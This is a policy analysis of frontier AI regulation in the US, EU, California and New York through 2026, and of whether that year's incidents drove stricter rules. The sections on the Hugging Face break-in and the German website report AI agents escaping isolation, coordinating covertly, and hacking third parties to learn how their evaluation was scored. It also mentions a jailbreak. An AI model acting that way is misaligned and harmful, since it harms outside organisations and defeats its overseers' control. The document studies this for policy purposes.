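President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 required companies developing the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their red-team tests (Federal Register, 2023). The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on those tests. Until it did, companies had to report test results only for certain dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, and only if they had run such tests.

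The duty applied to companies that trained or planned to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *Certified Safe* noted in 2024 that no existing model had used that much. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

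President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. CIO Dive reports that he called the requirement overly burdensome and bad for innovation. Because the requirement came from an executive order, he could end it without a vote in Congress. Under his own order of June 2026, companies submit models for testing voluntarily, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes that order as "stopping short of formal licensing".

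### Europe's compulsory tests

The EU's AI Act makes testing itself compulsory. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

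A July 2025 code of practice adds detail to these rules. A company that signs it agrees that, before releasing a model, it will send a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. It also agrees to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it set in advance. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. Its chief global affairs officer complained that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. A company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

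Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) explains that these duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaching them until August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also take a model off the market. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a spokesman said in September it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

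The faster the Commission can find a dangerous model, the closer this power comes to a veto over release. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the enforcement team has 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it got its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

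The law may also exempt AI models while their developers are still testing them. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that some lawyers interpret its research exemption this way. If they are right, the Commission would have the least authority over a new model during testing, when a drug regulator has the most authority over a new drug.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to apply on the same day as the new enforcement powers. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

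### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the old federal threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role outside evaluators played.

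SB 53 does not name any test that a company must run or any result that would be good enough. For example, a company's framework must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum for using them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's breach of its own framework. The law therefore makes voluntary promises enforceable, but each company still decides what to promise. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A vague framework carries less legal risk than a demanding one, so companies have an incentive to keep theirs vague.

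The EU's maximum penalty is 3% of revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million, which is small for a company of that size.

SB 53 covers a developer's own use of its models, which a rule that applied only at release would miss. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from this use, normally every three months. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents," but loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A near miss counts if the model deceived its developer outside a test in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but many other near misses would not.

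New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and again in its final version in March 2026, will take effect on January 1, 2027. Most of its duties match California's, but companies will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but does not have to contain any evidence that a model is safe.

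New York's financial regulator will have broad power to write rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But legislators have not given it an instruction like the one the FDA was carrying out when it defined a well-controlled study in 1970.

### How far the rules fall short of approval

| Part of the standard | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | EU AI Act and code | California and New York | Voluntary frameworks |
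|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The results of its tests | That it has assessed and reduced systemic risks | That it has a framework and follows it | Whatever it has promised |
| When | On a continuing basis | Throughout a model's life, with a report before release under the code | Before or at release, with regular reports on internal use | Usually before release |
| If the regulator does nothing | The model can go on sale | The model can go on sale | The model can go on sale | The company decides |
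| Method | Federal guidance, once written | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial tests | The company's choice | The company's choice |
| How convincing | No rule | Under the code, good enough to meet the company's own criteria | No rule | Good enough to meet the company's own limits |
| Who tests and who checks | The company tests and the government receives the results | The company tests, and the Commission can run its own evaluation | The company tests, and the state can sue over false statements or broken promises | The company, and any outsiders it invites |

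The EU comes closest to approval regulation. It requires tests and can act against a model, but companies do not have to wait for its decision before releasing one. The American rules have neither a full testing requirement nor a full veto. California and New York require companies to describe and report their assessments, but not to run particular tests.

Officials' lack of power to block a model's release also weakens developers' existing duties. Carpenter and Ezell note that even a profitable drug company has strong reasons to behave well toward the FDA, because it will need approval for its next drug. An AI developer on bad terms with California officials can still release its next model on schedule.

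### What produced the rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. National governments were already discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, but negotiators added the testing duties for the most powerful models in 2023, when AI was getting far more public attention. ChatGPT therefore probably changed what the law contained, although the EU would have had an AI law without it.

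The release of ChatGPT was sudden and widely noticed, like one of Birkland's focusing events, but it wasn't a disaster. Millions of people could try the product and judge its abilities for themselves. That would have made expert warnings easier to believe, and a government that believed them would have had reason to raise its estimate of L, the harm a bad model could do.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among the public supporters of approval regulation. Biden's executive order that October required much less than approval regulation would. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that let the administration demand information from companies. A licensing system would almost certainly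 have needed a new law from Congress. The president's limited powers therefore explain the order's modest content at least as well as any doubt about the danger does.

Companies were most willing to support duties that resembled what they already did. The California and New York legislatures both described published frameworks as an industry best practice, and justified their laws by saying that some developers' disclosures were inconsistent or insufficient. A company that already publishes its test results loses little if the law makes its rivals do the same. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Aircraft makers had supported inspection in the 1920s for a similar reason. Advocacy groups also mattered, since three sponsored SB 53.

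Competition between states spread the rules but did not make them stricter. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

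Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Federal pressure may have contributed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that she signed the Act soon after Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. Matching California gave companies one less reason to complain of conflicting state rules. New York moved from a stricter bill toward California's more lenient law, the reverse of what happened with REACH.

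### The vetoed bill and its replacement

California considered two AI safety bills a year apart, both by state senator Scott Wiener. No AI disaster had preceded either. The first, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits and a way to shut their models down. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

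SB 1047 would have set a standard that a model could fail, though it was not quite approval regulation because a developer would not have needed a regulator's permission. SB 53 sets no such standard. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as very light-touch.

The legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill, in August 2024, although no disaster had occurred. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, but he objected that the bill lacked a basis in evidence and singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

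Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 singled out the largest models cannot explain why he signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, because SB 53 does the same. His objection about evidence is a more plausible explanation, since SB 53 follows the advice of the experts he consulted after the veto, who recommended starting with transparency. But he chose those experts, and their broad view of what counts as evidence did not rule out a stricter law.

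Opposition from companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta in the case of SB 1047, probably mattered too. With no disaster in the news, Newsom could side with them without defending a product that had just killed people. Hochul was in a similar position when she narrowed New York's bill. These two cases suggest that the lack of a disaster limited what the laws contained, mainly by leaving governors free to weaken what legislatures had passed.

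The EU complicates this explanation because it adopted compulsory tests and a power of recall without a disaster either. It was adding to a law already under negotiation, it had a long tradition of product safety regulation, and fewer of the leading developers were based there. Its 1990 rule on genetically modified organisms shows that even a veto can be adopted without a disaster.

Legislators may instead have stopped short of requiring approval because nobody had tests good enough to decide which models to refuse. If poor tests were the main obstacle, then after a serious AI incident governments would keep asking for reports until the tests improved. If the main obstacle was the lack of a disaster, they would start seeking the power to block models even while the tests were poor.

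## What the capability demonstrations and incidents of 2026 changed

In 2026 American officials began seeking the power to block AI models, even though the tests were still poor and no AI system had killed large numbers of people. The Trump administration used export controls to much the same effect, and by December members of Congress had published three bills that would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model. None of the three bills is law, and the lack of a disaster may be one reason.

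Some legislators already wanted compulsory testing before the events of 2026. A 2024 Senate bill, *Preserving American Dominance*, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have created a federal testing program for the most powerful models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have had to hand over code, training data and model weights on request before they could deploy a model. Regulators would not have had a full veto, because a developer that took part could still have released its model. One of the bill's stated aims is to make sure that regulators decide "on the basis of empirical testing".

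| Date in 2026 | Step | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Steady gains in AI hacking ability |
| Start of June | President Trump orders voluntary reviews of frontier models | Mythos |
| June 4 | House members publish the Great American AI Act as a draft | Months of negotiation, Mythos and a new Illinois bill |
| June | Export controls lead Anthropic to shut down two models | A reported way around one model's safeguards |
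| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | A cybersecurity test |
| July 23 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | The June draft |
| September 9 | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory rules | News of another OpenAI incident |
| September 11 | Reuters reports a Senate draft with a power to block models | The incidents and the companies' requests |
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | September's debate, with elections a month away |
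| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | The July break-in |
| Early December | SAFE AI and MONITOR join a revised FRONTIER Act | The midterm elections |

Alarming events came so often that almost any political step would have followed one within a few weeks, so timing alone is weak evidence that an event prompted a step. It is more useful to check whether the content of each step matched what had just happened, and whether the people who took it had wanted something different before.

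### Mythos and the White House order

Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025 as overly burdensome. Seventeen months later, he signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) dates the signing to a few days before June 4.

Mythos is the most likely reason for the change. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, describes the April announcement as a turning point in the policy debate and at the White House. Roll Call's description of the new process as "voluntary cyber reviews" also supports this explanation, because Mythos had become famous for its hacking ability.

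A capability demonstration has a different effect from a disaster. In the approval threshold, it is a reason to raise the estimate of L, the harm a bad release could do, but it doesn't show how often that harm will occur. It also has no victims for campaigners to name. Officials can check it, however. A company has a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful, but the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests and saw Mythos complete a simulated attack that no earlier model had finished.

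The House draft had more than one cause. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support an AI bill that overrode state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. Their draft required the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

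Much of that draft was older than Mythos. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it incorporated text from several bipartisan bills, including a longstanding one that would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The frameworks resembled those that California already required. State laws also added pressure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had just passed a frontier AI bill, and the draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Mythos probably affected the timing by bringing in a Democratic sponsor, but little in the catastrophic-risk provisions seems to have depended on it.

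### Approval without published criteria

Later in June the White House went well beyond voluntary reviews. When Anthropic decided to widen access to Mythos and another model, Claude Fable, the administration responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut both models down. Fable returned weeks later with tighter safeguards, which more often passed requests to a weaker model. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

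This account comes from a commentary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which calls the process "a licensing system in disguise". Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI but argues that the White House process is worse in some respects. The FDA has to base its decisions on technical grounds, give reasons and allow appeals. The government acted on Fable after another private organization reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and it justified the action with verbal evidence rather than a published evaluation. Anthropic then had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. Nobody outside those talks knows why the government considered the model too dangerous and later safe enough to return.

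Some members of Congress from both parties made the same complaint in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision and gave the administration until June 26 to answer.

The administration's reply is in the order itself, which says not to interpret the process as a licensing regime or as vetting before release. Companies submit models voluntarily and can still sell models that nobody has reviewed. There is also a practical argument for some secrecy, since publishing the details of a jailbreak would help people use it. But the government could withhold those details and still explain how serious a weakness has to be before it will act.

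The order does not formally establish approval regulation, and the Fable episode doesn't quite fit the definition either. Under approval regulation, required tests inform the decision. Anthropic said it had already tested Fable with government officials, who had assured it that the model was safe, so the export controls were closer to an emergency power that the government used as a veto. This also weakens Cato's conclusion that companies which refuse to take part in the reviews will face retaliation. Anthropic had taken part, which suggests that cooperating gives companies little protection.

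The episode shifted the burden of proof, whatever its legal label. Anthropic had been able to offer its models unless the government objected, but after the controls it had to satisfy officials who had not published a standard. The FDA was in a similar position in the 1960s, before court defeats led it to publish detailed rules. Because Anthropic settled its dispute in private, no judge had the opportunity to ask the White House for similar rules.

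### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently in large part to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

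Mythos had shown officials how much damage a model could do if someone misused it. The Hugging Face break-in gave them evidence about how often models do harmful things that their developers did not intend, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company. In the sleeping-pill example, greater potential damage raises L, and more frequent unintended harm lowers the share of pills that are good. Either change is a reason to demand more evidence.

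But more testing before release would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during a test. A law that only required more evaluations might create more opportunities for such accidents. A rule about how developers contain and monitor models during testing would address the cause.

Congress did not respond quickly. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, but it was the core of their June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress, and that the sponsors cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. News of the break-in may have encouraged that change, but New York had adopted a 72-hour deadline in March, and copying it would have been an easy way to satisfy people who objected to overriding state law.

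The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* defines an incident more broadly than California does. It includes loss of control over a model even if this causes no death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in could have been reportable under the federal bill.

In early September, Reuters reported another case. OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board, and OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. The Senate was in recess until September 14 (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The German case happened two months before the break-in at Hugging Face but could not influence Congress until Reuters reported it. Thalidomide's political effect in the United States was delayed in the same way.

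Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, offers the clearest sign that the year's events changed someone's position. Earlier in 2026 she had co-sponsored a bill directing CAISI to develop voluntary testing standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that on October 7 she proposed federal standards with "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups. Her principles appear to refer to the summer's incidents when they mention agents "escaping secure testing environments", but not when they mention models that improve themselves. An aide said that government experts might be best at testing whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators.

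On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Of all the steps taken in 2026, this one depended most clearly on a particular incident, because the state could not have made this claim without the break-in. If a court decides which precautions OpenAI should have taken, other developers will have a strong reason to take them too, although a lawsuit does not set a testing standard in advance.

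### Why September produced no law

On September 9, OpenAI asked Congress to regulate it and its competitors before adjourning. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists its requests, including common protocols for testing and independent assessment, mandatory monitoring for misalignment, and alignment evaluations that models would have to pass before deployment. OpenAI also wanted developers to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Five days earlier, Reuters had reported that OpenAI kept such a case quiet.

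OpenAI's position had changed, since it had fought California's SB 1047 in 2024 and at first opposed SB 53. The incidents are one likely reason, because they gave customers and investors reason to doubt the company's promises, much as passengers doubted airlines in the 1920s. Another likely reason is that rules were coming anyway. OpenAI also supported four California bills, on subjects including independent evaluation and standards for auditors, and Governor Newsom had signed two of them the day before. The company hoped Congress would later turn the states' rules into a national standard.

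Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. With "gates", for example, the kind depends on who decides whether a model passes. A gate adds little to companies' existing voluntary frameworks if the developer decides, but it is approval regulation if a regulator does. If OpenAI supported a bill that gave someone else the final decision, that would be much better evidence that it had changed its mind than its support for gates in general.

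In September 2026, a federal AI safety law seemed possible for a few days. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. The negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar. Stan explains that the bill would have let a company go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model, and that it would have overridden state AI laws. By September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut".

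In Kingdon's account of policy windows, a reform needs to be ready when its issue gets attention. The Senate negotiators had no published text, but the House had a complete bill in FRONTIER, so a missing draft cannot be the whole explanation. Opposition from Republican leaders mattered more. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, describes two television interviews on September 13 in which House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. David Sacks, who had shaped the administration's hands-off approach, told Anthropic's chief executive that the leading companies did not need anyone's permission to slow down. By contrast, the president wanted a drug bill in 1962, and both chambers passed it unanimously.

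The Senate talks also did not correspond closely to the incidents. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which neither Mythos nor the break-in had demonstrated. He had canceled a committee session on AI legislation scheduled for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

President Trump acted instead, though on September 14 he had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner reported. By early December the task force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. This changes who checks a company's evidence, which is the part of the standard the Senate had been arguing about. Because the task force was created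 by the president and not by statute, he or a successor could drop the requirement as easily as Trump dropped Biden's.

It is hard to tell whether the incidents or the approaching elections moved Trump, because both explanations fit the dates. A memo or draft plan from before September would help distinguish between them.

### The three bills of December 2026

None of the three bills is law. On December 2, Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the SAFE AI Act's text, a discussion draft that its sponsors had not yet formally introduced. The next day, it carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement that he was introducing the MONITOR Act. Trahan has revised FRONTIER, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

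*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
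| Before which uses | Internal use and release | Release | The July version required reports with new releases |
| Against what standard | Safety standards set by the government | Evaluations overseen by the new regulator | No binding federal safety standard |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | The government, which must approve each model | The government; in July, the commerce secretary by emergency order |
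| If the government does nothing | Depends on the final wording | The model stays off the market | The model can go on sale |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. It has the most independent testers, and it covers models that companies use internally but have not released. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a required level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research.

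MONITOR has a stricter default than SAFE AI. Under MONITOR, a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it, as with drugs since 1962. SAFE AI would let the commerce secretary block a model, but only if the secretary acted would the model be blocked. If the final text of SAFE AI lets a developer proceed when evaluators run out of time, as the 1938 drug law did for drug companies, an understaffed regulator would make it much weaker than MONITOR.

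FRONTIER requires the least of developers before release, but it grants a broad emergency power. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the version introduced in July would let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model even if only the developer was using it. The verification organizations would need federal licenses. This could make developers less likely to shop for a lenient auditor, though the government would still rely on tests it had not run.

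The bills also differ in their timetables. SAFE AI would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its duties would begin only after 18 months. By then, the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete would have grown about fourteenfold at the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February. The July version of FRONTIER set a shorter timetable for its rules. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and the licensing of verification organizations. The bill gave that work to a new under secretary of commerce.

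Parts of these bills look like responses to the summer's incidents. SAFE AI's liability rule covers almost exactly what happened to Hugging Face, a third party that OpenAI's agents attacked without being instructed to. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of SAFE AI's sponsors, complained in a statement from her office that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Her co-sponsor Don Beyer cited recent incidents and warnings from experts. Schiff gave similar reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and added that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". Sponsors tend to mention the latest alarming event, so their statements are weaker evidence of the incidents' influence than the liability rule is.

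Other parts are older. Legislators had proposed a Commerce Department review office in 2024 and mandatory federal testing in 2025. Even the attention to internal use came before the break-in. SB 53 already required reports on internal use, and the June House draft covered the risk of a model escaping oversight inside its developer.

The treatment of state laws changed most between June and December. The June draft, the July bill and the Senate's September draft would all have overridden some state AI laws, but none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. The incidents may have made it harder to defend weakening state protections, but the elections are a simpler explanation. In June Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a bill through a Republican House, and Obernolte wanted to override state laws. By December she could expect a Democratic majority. The elections may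 not fully explain the change, though, because SAFE AI's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, praised the bill for leaving room for states to set their own safeguards.

### Focusing event, near misses or gradual pressure

The break-in is the strongest candidate for the year's focusing event. It was sudden, it harmed a particular organization, and it showed that worse harm was possible. But Congress did not pass a law in the next five months, and the main federal steps before July came too early to be responses to it. The lack of a law is only weak evidence that the break-in did not matter, because Congress took 26 months to change the certification rules after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash.

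Gradual pressure explains much of what the bills contain. Reformers had been drafting them since at least 2024, states had passed their own laws, and companies already published frameworks. But gradual pressure does not explain how quickly the administration and OpenAI acted in 2026. Within about two months of the Mythos announcement, an administration that had abolished mandatory reporting was reviewing models and then restricting them. Within ten weeks of the break-in, OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules.

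The year looks most like a series of near misses that sped up reforms already under way, with Mythos as the first warning. A series of incidents can change officials' minds even if no single one does. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that current models are seriously unsafe, and would support compulsory testing if they thought the chance was above 50%. Suppose also that an incident like the break-in has a 60% chance of happening in a given period if the models are unsafe and a 10% chance if they are not. One incident raises their estimate from 10% to 40%, which is not enough. A second raises it to 80%. But this calculation assumes the incidents are independent, and the German website and Hugging Face cases both involved OpenAI agents. If they had the same cause, such as poor isolation at one company, the second should raise the estimate much less.

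Later events would help to test this judgment. If officials have learned that AI is more dangerous than they thought, their support for testing should last after the incidents leave the news, but it should fade if they were mainly reacting to attention. The December bills were stricter than the July one, which is consistent with learning, but the elections had also changed the sponsors' prospects by then. A Republican leader who opposed compulsory tests in September and supported them in 2027 when no incident was in the news would be better evidence of learning, because the elections gave Republicans less reason to change position.

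Public opinion could also distinguish between the explanations. A focusing event should produce a sharp rise in concern after July, whereas gradual pressure should produce a steady one. Hashim and colleagues report a poll for their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. A single poll cannot show when people came to that view, but monthly polls asking the same question since early 2026 could.

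Earlier drafts would help show what shaped the bills' content. If the sponsors of SAFE AI or MONITOR had written a government veto into private drafts before April, gradual pressure would be a larger part of the explanation. If the veto first appeared after July, the incidents probably affected the bills' content as well as when their sponsors published them.

Europe is a partial comparison, because its officials heard the same news. The European Commission gained enforcement powers over frontier models in August 2026, a date legislators had set years earlier. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's September requests were close to an approach that Brussels had "just agreed to thin out". The same incidents therefore did not push every government toward stricter rules. But the EU already required developers to test their most powerful models, so it needed fewer new rules than the United States did. A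 better comparison would be a country that had no such rules in April and no national election due.
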